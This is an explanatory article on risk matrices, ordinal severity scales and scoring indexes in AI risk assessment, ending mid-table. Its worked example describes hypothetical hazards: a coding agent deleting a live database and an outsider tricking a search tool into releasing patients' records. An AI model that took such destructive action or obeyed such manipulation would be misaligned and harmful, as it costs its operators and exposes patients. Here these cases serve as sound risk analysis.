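# Risk matrices and ordinal severity scales in AI risk assessment

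## How a risk matrix works

A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity. A user judges how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then finds the cell where the two judgements meet and reads off a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high". Armed forces, oil companies, hospitals and local councils use these grids to decide which hazards to deal with first. People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted both the grid and its ranked scales of harm. The long-running argument about whether the ratings put hazards in the right order now extends to AI.

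### Building a small matrix

Take an invented company that uses an AI model to answer customers, to write and deploy code, and to search a store of medical records. Its safety team lists three hazards for the coming year:

- The chatbot promises customers refunds that the company does not owe. Probability 60%, loss $50,000.
- The coding agent deletes a live database. Probability 30%, loss $2 million.
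- An outsider tricks the search tool into releasing patients' records in bulk. Probability 0.5%, loss $400 million.

Real teams seldom have figures this exact, but with them a reader can check the grid's answer.

The team first defines its levels. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis typically has three to eight bands, which may be plain words ("remote"), numerical ranges, or something in between. This team picks three bands per axis and gives each one numerical bounds. There is no theory for choosing these bounds. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) reports that in the oil and gas industry, many practitioners take the ranges from a company manual, and the most common grid is five by five.

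Next the team places the hazards. The refunds are likely and minor, the deletion is likely and severe, and the release of records is unlikely and catastrophic. Then it colours the cells, usually green for risks it will accept, yellow for those it will watch and reduce if it can, and red for those it must reduce. With words in place of colours, the result looks like this:

| Probability per year | Minor (under $100,000) | Severe ($100,000 to under $10 million) | Catastrophic ($10 million or more) |
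|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (20% or more) | Medium: refunds | High: database | High |
| Possible (1% to under 20%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely (under 1%) | Low | Low | Medium: records |

In the resulting ranking, the database comes first, and the refunds and the records tie for second. Finally, the team enters the risks in a risk register, a list of identified risks, usually with a rating, an owner and planned measures for each.

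| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Owner | Planned measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes database | Likely | Severe | High | Head of engineering | Human approval for deletions |
| Chatbot promises refunds | Likely | Minor | Medium | Head of customer service | Automatic check against refund policy |
| Bulk release of records | Unlikely | Catastrophic | Medium | Head of security | Cap on records per search |

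Registers in practice often hold more than this. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for weapons and other military systems, requires each programme to keep a hazard tracking system that records the initial risk, the target risk, the measures chosen, proof that they worked, and each formal decision to accept the remaining risk. The invented company's register, though, does not keep the 0.5% or the $400 million, so a manager who opens it six months later finds "unlikely" and "catastrophic" and cannot recover the figures.

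### Expected loss

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability:

expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

A cyclist who each year faces a 10% chance of losing a $500 bicycle to theft and a 20% chance of a $50 repair has an expected annual loss of $50 + $10 = $60. This is the average yearly loss over many such years.

The company's expected annual loss is $30,000 from the refunds, $600,000 from the database and $2 million from the records. The records should rank first, but the grid places them below the database and level with the refunds, even though their expected loss is more than three times the database's and about 67 times the refunds'. Risk analysts call it rank reversal when a smaller risk gets a higher rating than a larger one, and it is among the criticisms that the risk analyst Tony Cox has made of risk matrices.

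According to JPT, people who work with risk matrices themselves define risk as consequence multiplied by probability, which is expected loss.

### Ordinal and ratio scales

Part of the trouble is that the levels of an ordinal scale have an order but no defined distances or ratios between them. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how much their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry. A menu that marks dishes mild, medium and hot uses an ordinal scale. Customers can tell that hot is hotter than medium, but not by how much. The restaurant could number the dishes 1, 2, 3 or 1, 10, 50 without telling customers anything more.

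A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios between its values are meaningful. Counting eggs is one of Stevens's examples. Twelve eggs are twice as many as six, whether they are counted singly or in dozens. The only change a ratio scale allows is multiplication by a constant, as in converting feet to inches. Deaths and dollars are also measured on ratio scales.

Stevens used the distinction to warn about averaging ordinal numbers. The median stays with the same item however one renumbers the levels, but the mean may not, and it is wrong to the extent that the steps differ in size. He accepted such averages because they often led to useful results, but he wanted people to be careful with the conclusions. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that modern users of his scheme fail to deal with long-standing criticisms and ignore decades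 of progress in data analysis. Whatever the merits of the full scheme, the distinction matters for the invented company. The database loss is 40 times the refund loss and the records loss is 200 times the database loss, but each of those gaps is one step on the severity axis.

Severity levels remain ordinal even when they have numerical bounds. In 2012, the Department of Defense set bounds of $100,000, $1 million and $10 million between its four severity categories. Dollars form a ratio scale, but the category numbers only rank severity, with 1 as the worst. Category 1 covers any event that causes at least one death or a loss of at least $10 million, with no upper limit.

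### Fat-tailed harm

An open top level matters most for fat-tailed harm, in which rare extreme cases account for much of the expected loss. Suppose that 99 out of 100 kitchen fires ruin a pan and a patch of wall, at $200 each, and one burns down the house, at $300,000. The typical fire costs $200, but the average is about $3,200, and the house fire accounts for 94% of the total damage.

A single severity level can cover industrial losses of very different sizes. JPT describes a severity scale whose top level, "catastrophic", begins at $20 million. BP lost around $50 billion from the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout, about 2,500 times that threshold, but this loss would go in the same column as one just over $20 million.

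Fat tails also make it hard to choose a cell for a hazard. A fire can cause no harm or several deaths, and the Ministry of Defence concedes that it can be difficult to choose one pair of likelihood and consequence to represent that range. One convention is to rate the worst potential outcome, as the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) did in its definition of severity. A team that rates the kitchen fire this way must then enter the probability of losing the house, not the much higher probability of a fire.

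### From weapons programmes to council offices

The US military issued the first version of its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969. System safety is the practice of finding and controlling hazards in a weapon or other system, from design to disposal. The Department of Defense's 1977 revision already had both axes of a risk matrix, with four severity categories, from "catastrophic" (death or loss of the system) to "negligible", and six probability levels, from "frequent" to "impossible". Early in a design, when engineers could still remove a hazard altogether, contractors generally needed to assess only severity. They used probability later to prioritize the remaining hazards.

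The 1984 edition of MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard, included a grid of five probability levels by four severity categories. The 2012 edition requires programmes to use such a grid unless they get formal approval for a variant. It also requires a representative of the system's future users to formally agree before anyone accepts a risk rated "serious" or "high".

Civilian organisations adopted the risk matrix largely through general risk management standards. In November 1995 the standards bodies of Australia and New Zealand published AS/NZS 4360, which Chris Peace, writing for safety practitioners, calls the first published standard on risk management. Standards Australia/Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (1995) set out a process for any public, private or community body to identify risks, analyse them, compare them with criteria, treat them and monitor them.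 The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used the 2004 edition as the first draft of ISO 31000, published in 2009. According to the preface of Standards Australia/Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (2009), the process did not change.

In its handbook to ISO 31000, Standards Australia (2013) tells readers to define scales for consequences, decide how to express likelihood, and then use a table or matrix to get the level of risk. Standards Malaysia (2011) adopted an edition of the companion standard on risk assessment techniques that contains an example of a risk ranking matrix. A writer for the safety magazine ISHN recalls that workplaces afterwards had matrices of every size from 3×3 to 5×6, and risk registers "almost as a given".

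The *Risk Matrix* from Greater Dandenong, a council in Melbourne, is a typical 5×5 grid with a management instruction for each rating. An "extreme" risk requires immediate action and oversight by the executive team, a "high" risk requires senior management's attention, and staff handle a "low" risk through routine procedures.

### Why people like it

A group with a list of hazards can fill in a risk matrix in an afternoon. The Ministry of Defence values the quick view it gives of the most significant issues, and senior managers can see the main risks without reading through the small ones. The matrix is also easy to explain to people with no training in risk analysis. A single matrix can cover injuries, pollution and financial losses if its makers can express them in common terms such as money.

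The other main attraction of a risk matrix is that it needs little data. Wall (2011) reports in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that defenders often call the matrix the only available approach where numbers are scarce or do not exist. Wall, an analyst at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks they should have their experts build quantitative models instead. The saving in data is also smaller than it looks, because anyone who rates a hazard "unlikely" on a scale with numerical bounds has roughly estimated its probability.

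The popularity of risk matrices is weak evidence that their ratings are any good. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel looked for published scientific studies showing that matrices improve risk decisions and found none, according to the JPT article summarising their paper. The Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix for rough screening and warns against using it as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. Some benefits of the matrix don't depend on accurate ratings. For example, the ISHN writer, who calls its flaws self-evident, credits it with getting workers to talk about risk.

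### Grids, severity scales and scores

People often use "risk rating" for different things, and a hazard can rank very differently under each. A grid combines likelihood and severity, while a severity scale used alone leaves likelihood out, so "catastrophic" on such a scale describes only how bad the harm would be if it happened. Of the company's three hazards, the release of patients' records ranks first on severity alone but ties for second in the grid. The difference matters for AI because experts have rated 24 AI risks on a five-level severity scale.

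To get a numerical score, someone must also assign numbers to the levels and do arithmetic with them. If the company numbers its levels from 1 to 3 and multiplies likelihood by severity, the database scores 6, and the refunds and the records score 3 each. Some matrices use other formulas. For example, Wall reproduces a US Army grid with likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4, in which each printed score equals 0.4 times the likelihood plus 0.6 times the severity. The Army gave no reason for the numbering or the weights.

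Scores can have a sound basis. In a shipping index that the Ministry of Defence describes, the levels on both axes are logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor. Adding the two levels is therefore equivalent to multiplying the quantities, and the sum tracks the logarithm of the risk.

### When a rating is right

One way to test any of these ratings is to check whether it ranks risks in order of expected loss and, if it doesn't, whether there is a good reason. A different order can be justified because expected loss is itself a choice of measure. It treats one accident that kills 100 people as equal to 100 accidents that kill one person each, and many people reject that.

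Regulators sometimes build an aversion to many deaths at once into their criteria. They plot the number of deaths in an accident against how often accidents at least that deadly occur, with both scales logarithmic, and draw a line above which the risk is intolerable. In the edition of the techniques standard that Standards Malaysia (2021) adopted, a steeper line expresses more of this aversion. Accidents that kill 100 or more people must be 100 times rarer than accidents that kill at least one if the line's slope is −1, and 10,000 times rarer if it is −2.

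Wall argues that probability and outcome do not determine how much a risk matters until the decision maker has also said how bad each outcome would be. He argues that a matrix's colours and scores are meaningless if someone else chose them.

The invented company could justify ranking the database above the records by giving large losses less weight than their size in dollars. Extra weight for catastrophes would put the records even further ahead. Psychologists find that people's distress grows more slowly than their losses, and Wall models this by raising the size of the loss to a power, 0.7 in his worked example. On that curve, a $400 million loss feels only about 41 times as bad as a $2 million loss, although it is 200 times as large. The database hazard is 60 times as likely, so it ranks first, as it does in the grid. But the curve describes how people feel about losses, and a company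 that holds other people's medical records would need some argument for ranking its hazards by it. Nobody at the company made that argument when colouring in the grid's nine cells.

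## Multiplying scores that only express an order

When the invented company numbered each axis from 1 to 3 and multiplied, the database scored highest and the refunds tied with the patients' records. Suppose the safety team keeps the likelihood numbers but labels minor, severe and catastrophic harm 1, 2 and 10. The levels keep their order, and every hazard stays in the same cell. The refunds still score 3 × 1 = 3 and the database 3 × 2 = 6, but the records now score 1 × 10 = 10 and move from joint last to first.

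Both sets of labels are equally correct on an ordinal scale, so the product of two level numbers has no fixed meaning. The product depends partly on the hazard and partly on the numbering, which nobody at the company chose as a judgement about risk.

### How renumbering flips a ranking

Even when levels are simply numbered 1 to 6, the ranking of two hazards can depend on which end of the scale is the worst. Suppose likelihood and severity each have six levels, with 6 as the worst. Hazard A has likelihood 6 and severity 2, so its product is 12. Hazard B has 4 on both axes and scores 16, so B ranks as the greater risk. If the levels are numbered the other way, with 1 as the worst, A becomes (1, 5) and scores 5, while B becomes (3, 3) and scores 9. Low scores now mean high risk, so A ranks above B.

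Reversing the numbers turns level a into 7 − a, and the new product is

(7 − a)(7 − b) = 49 − 7(a + b) + ab

The levels of A and B both add up to 8, so each new score is the old score minus 7. B still has the larger score, but larger scores are now good instead of bad, so the ranking of A and B reverses. This happens with any two hazards whose levels have the same sum but different products.

Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Numbering the scales in ascending order therefore raises the ranking of hazards in the middle of both scales, while descending order raises those at the extremes, such as very rare catastrophes.

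If one hazard is worse than another on one axis and at least as bad on the other, its product is higher under any positive numbering that keeps the levels in order. But people mostly want a score to compare hazards when one is likelier and the other is more severe. In that case, a team that numbers the two axes separately can always choose numbers, still in order, that rank either hazard first. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds whether or not one accepts Stevens's disputed rules about which statistics suit which scales.

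### A drilling hazard scored two ways

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) found this flip in an example that the trade magazine *World Oil* had presented as typical of the industry. The hazard is losing fluid while drilling one section of a well. It has three possible bad outcomes, the worst of which is a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
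|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid loss | 40% | $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranks first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (ranks second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (ranks second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (ranks third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (ranks third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (ranks first) |

Engineers who number upwards would deal with the blowout last, and those who number downwards would deal with it first. The magazine article used downward numbering but did not multiply the scores. Thomas and colleagues added the multiplication, which they describe as the more common practice.

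The two rankings can be checked against expected loss. For a later test, Thomas and colleagues put the three losses at $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million, which makes the expected losses $1.2 million for the fluid, $1.25 million for the well-control problem and $2.5 million for the blowout. The ascending scores put the three in exactly the wrong order. The descending scores correctly rank the blowout first, but only because they tend to rank extreme hazards high and the extreme hazard here is also the largest risk.

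To see what engineers do in practice, the three searched OnePetro, an online library of petroleum engineering papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices". They got 527 results and dropped 120 papers from before 2000. Of the remaining 407, they kept the 68 that both recommended risk matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated an example left 30. Five of these used descending scores, 24 used ascending ones, and their table lists no scoring system for the last. The sample shows that engineers publish both conventions, but it is a poor guide to how common each is across the industry because it includes only papers that promote matrices.

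### Moving the boundaries between levels

Thomas and colleagues then left the three outcomes alone and moved the boundaries between levels. They kept the lowest level on each axis as it was (up to 1% for probability, up to $100,000 for loss) and made each later boundary n times the one before. The probability boundaries then fall at 1%, n%, n²% and so on. They changed n on one axis at a time. With ascending scores and small changes to the probability boundaries, the results are:

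| n | Severe fluid loss | Well-control problem | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.20 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.25 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 6 = 18 |

The well-control problem goes from first to last to second, and the blowout goes from joint second to joint first to last. Moving one boundary from 9.9% to 11.4% and another from 4.6% to 5.1% is enough to cause these changes, because the outcomes at 10% and 5% each drop a level. Descending scores are just as sensitive to shifts in the loss boundaries. The blowout ranks last at n = 3.0, second at 3.2 and first at 3.4.

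Thomas and colleagues tried four combinations, and only ascending scores with moving loss boundaries gave the same ranking throughout. That combination ranked fluid loss first, well control second and blowout third, the reverse of the order by expected loss.

The test covers three outcomes from one example, and any system of levels has trouble with a hazard close to a boundary. Multiplication adds another problem, because the number of points lost by dropping one level on one axis depends on the score on the other. The well-control problem loses five points when its likelihood drops one level, while a hazard with a severity of 1 would lose one point.

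### The lie factor

How far do the scores distort the sizes of the risks? To measure this, Thomas and colleagues borrowed the "lie factor" from Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, who used it for charts drawn out of proportion to their numbers. For a move from one level to a higher one,

lie factor = proportional change in the underlying value ÷ proportional change in the score

In the drilling matrix, the midpoint of the third severity level is $625,000 and that of the fourth is $3 million. The loss rises by 380% while the score rises from 3 to 4, or 33%. The ratio of these two increases, called the lie factor, is 11.4. It would be 1 if scores grew in proportion to losses.

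Nine of the 30 papers gave enough figures to calculate a lie factor, and all nine had an average above 1 on at least one axis. The averages ran from 1 to 745 on the severity axis, and one paper reached 5,935 on the probability axis. These figures are underestimates because Thomas and colleagues left out the open-ended top severity levels, which would have made the result infinite.

A scale can have a high lie factor without being faulty. Suppose that each level on a scale stands for losses ten times as large as the level below. The lie factor from level 1 to 2 is 9, and for the next three steps it is 18, 27 and 36, although the scale is regular. Earthquake magnitudes would also have high lie factors. The distortion does harm when someone treats the numbers as proportional to the losses, as anyone who multiplies them does.

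When Bratvold presented the work at a conference in 2013, some practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Bratvold answered that people who use them are "having the wrong conversation". The drilling example supports him. A manager who sees 20 for the fluid loss and 12 for the blowout will conclude that the fluid loss is the bigger problem, although its expected loss is less than half that of the blowout.

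### Three ranks multiplied, three ranks added

Engineers in other industries use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways a product can fail and rate each one for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000. A brake failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection gets the same number, 40, as a squeaking seat rated 2, 5 and 4.

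Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that the severity ranks in FMEA combine four different kinds of effect, from annoyance to a failure of safety, on one scale. He also asks whether a hazard is any less severe because someone can detect it. Detection does reduce risk if someone can act on the warning, and an analyst could calculate the expected loss by multiplying the frequency of a fault by the probability that inspectors miss it and by the resulting loss. But a detection rank cannot replace that probability, because going from rank 10 to rank 1 always divides the score by ten, whether the better inspection misses one fault in five or one in a million.

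Krisper, a researcher at Graz University of Technology, sorts 24 problems with risk matrices into five phases, from choosing the factors to making the decision. Several concern the choice of numbers. If a team numbers its levels from 0, any hazard on the lowest level of one axis scores zero, however bad it is on the other. If a rating slips from 2 to 1, the product halves, even when the underlying estimate has barely changed. If one axis has equal steps and the other has tenfold steps, multiplying the level numbers treats a step on either axis as the same. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", but the same operation looks reasonable once numbers replace the words.

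Krisper's group was developing a rival quantitative method, so he had a stake in the argument. But he admits that some of the 24 problems also affect quantitative methods. Analysts can overlook an important factor under either approach, and they may wait years to learn whether an assessment was right.

Engineers using ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, add ranks instead. They rate a hazardous situation for severity (1 to 3), exposure, meaning how often drivers get into it (1 to 4), and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). A total of 6 or less requires only normal quality management. Totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to safety levels A to D, where D has the strictest requirements.

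Multiplication would sort the same hazards differently. A situation rated 2 on all three scales adds up to 6, which is below level A, and one rated 1, 4 and 2 adds up to 7, which reaches it, but both have a product of 8. Adding is better justified here because Krisper describes the three scales as logarithmic, like those of the shipping index.

The steps between exposure ranks, however, don't look equal. Rank 2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, rank 3 those that an average driver meets once a month or more, and rank 4 those that occur on almost every drive. For someone who drives every day, going from a few times a year to once a month multiplies exposure by perhaps four, and going from once a month to every drive multiplies it by about 30. Krisper also says that the standard leaves the line between ranks 2 and 3 unclear. A difference of one rank can greatly change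 the development effort. According to Krisper, moving a component from level D to level C halves it.

### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

Scores of this kind are also used for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists index methods, which turn several ratings into one number, and risk matrices as common ways to combine qualitative ratings. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, published such an index in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025). The method applies from August 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes the document among twelve published safety policies from AI developers. Simkin and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA was not then developing frontier models, by which they mean models more advanced than any in existence. NVIDIA (2026) describes its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, released in June, as "frontier-scale".

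Each hazard gets a score from 1 to 64, the product of three factors:

| Factor | How NVIDIA scores it |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency: 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Severity | Duration (0.5, 1 or 2) + speed of onset (0.5, 1 or 2) |
| Observability | Difficulty of detection (0.5, 1 or 2) + unpredictability (0.5, 1 or 2) |

There are 324 ways to fill in the five ratings but only 36 possible scores, none of them between 48 and 64. The template that Simkin and colleagues provide gives disinformation a score of 49, which their table cannot produce. In the same template, three controls reduce the score to 5. The method does not connect ratios of scores to ratios of risks, so this reduction does not show that the controls remove nine tenths of the risk.

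Different hazards can easily get the same score. For example, two hazards may both be localized and equally easy to detect. If one has a very low probability but instantaneous and permanent effects, it scores 1 × 4 × 1 = 4. If the other is highly probable but has gradual, temporary effects, it scores 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

Simkin and colleagues say that they learn little from the exact size of each risk and want to compare relative levels of risk. But the relative levels also depend on the numbers assigned to the ratings. If the company numbered the ratings for severity and observability 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0.5, 1 and 2, the frequent hazard would score 16 and the rare one 12. With 0.5, 1 and 4, the rare hazard would score 8 and the frequent one 4.

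The severity factor has a worse problem, which better arithmetic would not fix. It covers how long the harm lasts and how fast it arrives, but not how large it is. A fault that instantly and permanently deletes one photograph therefore gets the same severity score as one that instantly and permanently kills a thousand people.

NVIDIA uses a separate preliminary assessment, not the 1-to-64 score, to decide who must approve a model. The assessment rates the model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the model's level. A model at level 5 needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee.

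### Using only the order

That preliminary assessment suggests a good reply to the criticism, which is that a method can work with ordinal scales if it uses only their order. Taking the highest of three levels does this, provided that level 3 for autonomy is about as serious as level 3 for capabilities. A plain risk matrix also qualifies. Its makers colour each cell directly, so renumbering the rows and columns doesn't change any rating.

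In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) set out to rank whole categories of AI harm in this way. They argue that people can agree that bodily harm is worse than a financial loss, and a financial loss worse than an inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI controversies. Each records a category of harm, such as physical or reputational, and the group that suffered it.

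For the demonstration, Vei and colleagues made severity depend on who was harmed. They put nine groups in order, with artists and content creators at the bottom and the general public at the top, and stressed that users could choose another order. Their index for a category of harm is the area under a curve. Each severity level k, out of M levels, adds a strip whose width is fₖ, the share of the category's harms at that level, and whose average height is (k − ½)/M. Adding the strips gives

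index = Σ fₖ(k − ½)/M = (mean rank − ½)/M

Political and economic harms scored highest at 0.85, which corresponds to a mean rank of about 8.2 out of 9. Financial and business harms scored lowest at 0.51, a mean rank of about 5.1.

Vei and colleagues point out that changing the general public's severity from 9 to 10 does not change the index. Changing it to 1,000 would not either, because the formula replaces whatever labels people choose with the evenly spaced ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then averages them. The index therefore still relies on the mean of a set of ranks, which is the statistic Stevens warned about.

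The ranking by Vei and colleagues depends on equal distances between severity levels, although they say that they avoid any assumption about those distances. Suppose inconvenience counts as 1, financial loss as 2 and bodily harm as 3. One category of harm consists entirely of financial losses, and another consists of 60% inconveniences and 40% bodily harms. Their mean ranks are 2 and 1.8, so the index puts the financial category first, at 0.50 against 0.43. If bodily harm counted as 10 instead of 3, the means would be 2 and 4.6, and the second category would come first, even though the order of the three harms is the same.

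The checks by Vei and colleagues do not test this assumption. They compared the index with an older measure, the Criticality Index, and took the close match as support, but they also proved that each is a linear function of the other, so the two had to agree. In another check, they swapped neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times, and the rankings of the harm categories barely changed (correlations of 0.97 or more). Small disagreements about the order therefore matter little, but large ones can change the index a great deal. Across all possible orders of the nine groups, the index for political and economic harms runs from 0.13 to 0.86, and the order they chose puts it almost at the maximum.

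Order alone can rank two categories of harm when one has at least as large a share of its harms at or above every severity level as the other, and a larger share at or above some level. Any set of labels that increases with severity then gives the same ranking. The two categories in the example fail this condition, because the first has more harms at or above the level of financial loss and the second has more bodily injuries. To rank them, someone has to decide how many financial losses are as bad as one injury.

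## Range compression and rank reversal in the grid

Renumbering the levels cannot upset a plain risk matrix, but its colours can still put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose the invented company finds three more hazards, each with an expected annual loss of $72,000:

- A 36% chance of losing $200,000 is likely and severe, so its rating is high.
- A 2% chance of losing $3.6 million is possible and severe, so its rating is medium.
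- A 0.8% chance of losing $9 million is unlikely and severe, so its rating is low.

A risk matrix can give equal risks three different ratings. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Tony Cox traced errors of this kind to the geometry of the grid. Better colours and boundaries can reduce these errors but cannot eliminate them.

### Curved lines and straight borders

An iso-risk line joins all pairs of probability and loss that have the same expected loss. Cox lets both axes run from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is the worst harm under consideration, and multiplies the two to get the risk. The iso-risk line for a risk of 0.2 passes through a probability of 1 and a severity of 0.2, then 0.5 and 0.4, then 0.2 and 1. Its equation is probability = 0.2 ÷ severity, and it slopes downward along its whole length. Cell borders are horizontal or vertical. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem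 and its implications for project risk management* explains that a line that always slopes cannot follow these borders, so it has to cut through cells.

Each cell covers a range of risks, so hazards of very different size can get the same rating. This is called range compression. In a grid cut into equal thirds, risks in the centre cell run from 1/9 to 4/9. Those in the bottom left cell run from 0 to 1/9, so one risk there can be any number of times larger than another. Published scales can be even coarser. According to a Wolters Kluwer article, one or two deaths have to go in the same level as the loss of an aircraft with mass casualties on an example scale from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency.

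The ranges of different cells also overlap. A hazard near the top of a lower-rated cell can be a bigger risk than one near the bottom of a higher-rated cell, and then the grid reverses their ranks.

### Keeping red above green

Since some errors are unavoidable, Cox proposed a minimum requirement for grids called weak consistency. It requires every point in a red cell (the top rating) to have a higher risk than every point in a green cell (the bottom rating). It sets no condition on the cells in between, but it still rules out many colourings, as two short proofs show.

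No red cell can share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell lies directly to the left of a red one, and let c be the risk at the midpoint of their shared edge. The iso-risk line for c slopes down through the green cell, crosses the edge at that midpoint and continues down into the red cell. Green points just above the line have a risk greater than c, and red points just below it have a risk smaller than c. Some green points are therefore riskier than some red ones, which violates weak consistency. The same argument works if one cell lies above the other.

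**If the bottom left cell is green, no cell in the left column or bottom row can be red.** Severity falls to 0 in the left column and probability falls to 0 in the bottom row, so every cell there contains points with risk arbitrarily close to 0. The green corner cell also contains points with higher risk, such as 0.1 in a grid cut into thirds. A red cell in that column or row would therefore contain points with lower risk than some green points, which would again violate weak consistency.

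A weakly consistent grid with red and green cells therefore needs at least one more colour to keep them apart.

The invented company's grid passes both tests but is still not weakly consistent, because a high cell and a low cell that don't touch have overlapping ranges of expected loss. A 20% chance of losing $100,000 is likely and severe, so it is rated high, with an expected loss of $20,000. A 0.9% chance of losing $9.9 million is unlikely and severe, so it is rated low, although its expected loss is about $89,000.

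The team could remove the worst reversals by changing "likely and severe" from high to medium. Every low-rated hazard would then have an expected loss under $100,000, and every high-rated hazard would have at least that much. But the team would lose most of the ranking, since the refunds, the database and the patients' records would all be medium despite expected losses ranging from $30,000 to $2 million.

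### The only colouring left

Cox added two more conditions. One, betweenness, requires that a small worsening not move a hazard from the lowest rating to the highest. Any rising line from a green cell to a red cell must pass through a cell of another colour. The company's grid fails this condition too. It rates a 19% chance of losing $95,000 as low and a 21% chance of losing $105,000 as high, because the two cells meet at a corner.

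Consistent colouring says that equal risks should have equal ratings. No grid can achieve this for every rating, because iso-risk lines cut through cells, so Cox asks for it only at the extremes:

- A cell is red if it contains risks at least as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell.
- A cell is green if it contains risks at least as low as those in other green cells and none as high as those in any red cell.
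- A cell has an intermediate colour only if it lies between a red cell and a green one, or if its risks overlap with both.

Cox's theorem states that in a grid meeting all three conditions, every cell in the left column and the bottom row is green, and no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom is red. For three colours on a 3×3 grid, this leaves one possibility:

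| Likelihood | Lowest severity | Middle severity | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Middle | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Lowest | Green | Green | Green |

A 4×4 grid also has only one:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
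| 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

In a 3×3 matrix with each axis divided into equal thirds, a red centre cell would violate betweenness, because it touches the green bottom left cell at a corner. The cell for highest likelihood and middle severity cannot be red either. Its risks start at 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, while the cell for middle likelihood and lowest severity has risks from 0 to just under 2/9. If the first cell were red, consistent colouring would make the second green, and betweenness would fail because the two touch at a corner. By symmetry, the cell for middle likelihood and highest severity cannot be red, so only the top right cell is red. Its risks start at 4/9. Every cell in the left column and the bottom row has risks from 0 to at most 3/9, so all five are green. The remaining three cells lie between red and green and are yellow.

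Even this grid reverses ranks. A hazard with a severity of 1 and a probability just under 1/3 has a risk of almost 3/9 and is rated green, while a hazard in the centre cell with severity and probability both just over 1/3 has a risk of about 1/9 and is rated yellow. The first hazard gets the lower rating even though its risk is almost three times as large.

The theorem also requires the rarest catastrophes to be rated green. This rule is tolerable on Cox's axes, where severity stops at 1 and no risk in the bottom row can exceed a third of the maximum. It would be a bad rule for the invented company, whose "catastrophic" level has no upper limit. The release of patients' records would drop to low, the same rating as the refunds, even though it has the largest expected loss of the three original hazards.

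Glen Alleman, who worked on risk for a crewed spaceflight programme, objected to the conditions in the comments at Eight to Late. He argued that some systems have no middle state, so red and green cells may touch. The blog's author agreed that the conditions assume a risk that varies continuously. The objection holds where every failure destroys the vehicle, because severity is then fixed and the ranking depends on probability alone. A red cell can then sit directly above a green one without any reversal. The objection does not apply to a company that has to compare harms of different severity, such as refunds and leaked medical records.

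Most published grids don't meet the conditions. In the oil and gas papers that JPT describes, most authors coloured their cells inconsistently, and some red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones. Agencies that issue public hazard warnings increasingly use such grids too. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) reports that this can produce potentially perverse warnings, and proposes deriving warning levels from probability forecasts of how severe a hazard will be.

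### What "less than 10%" means

According to Cox, typical risk matrices can "correctly and unambiguously" compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A comparison is unambiguous only when the ratings alone guarantee which risk is larger, so matrices don't necessarily get the remaining pairs wrong. Under weak consistency, the ratings guarantee this when one hazard is red and the other is green.

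The rest can be worked out for hazards scattered evenly over the 3×3 grid above, with its axes cut into equal thirds. Red covers 1/9 of the area, yellow 3/9 and green 5/9. The results for a random pair are:

| Ratings of the two hazards | Share of pairs | What the grid tells the user |
|---|---|---|
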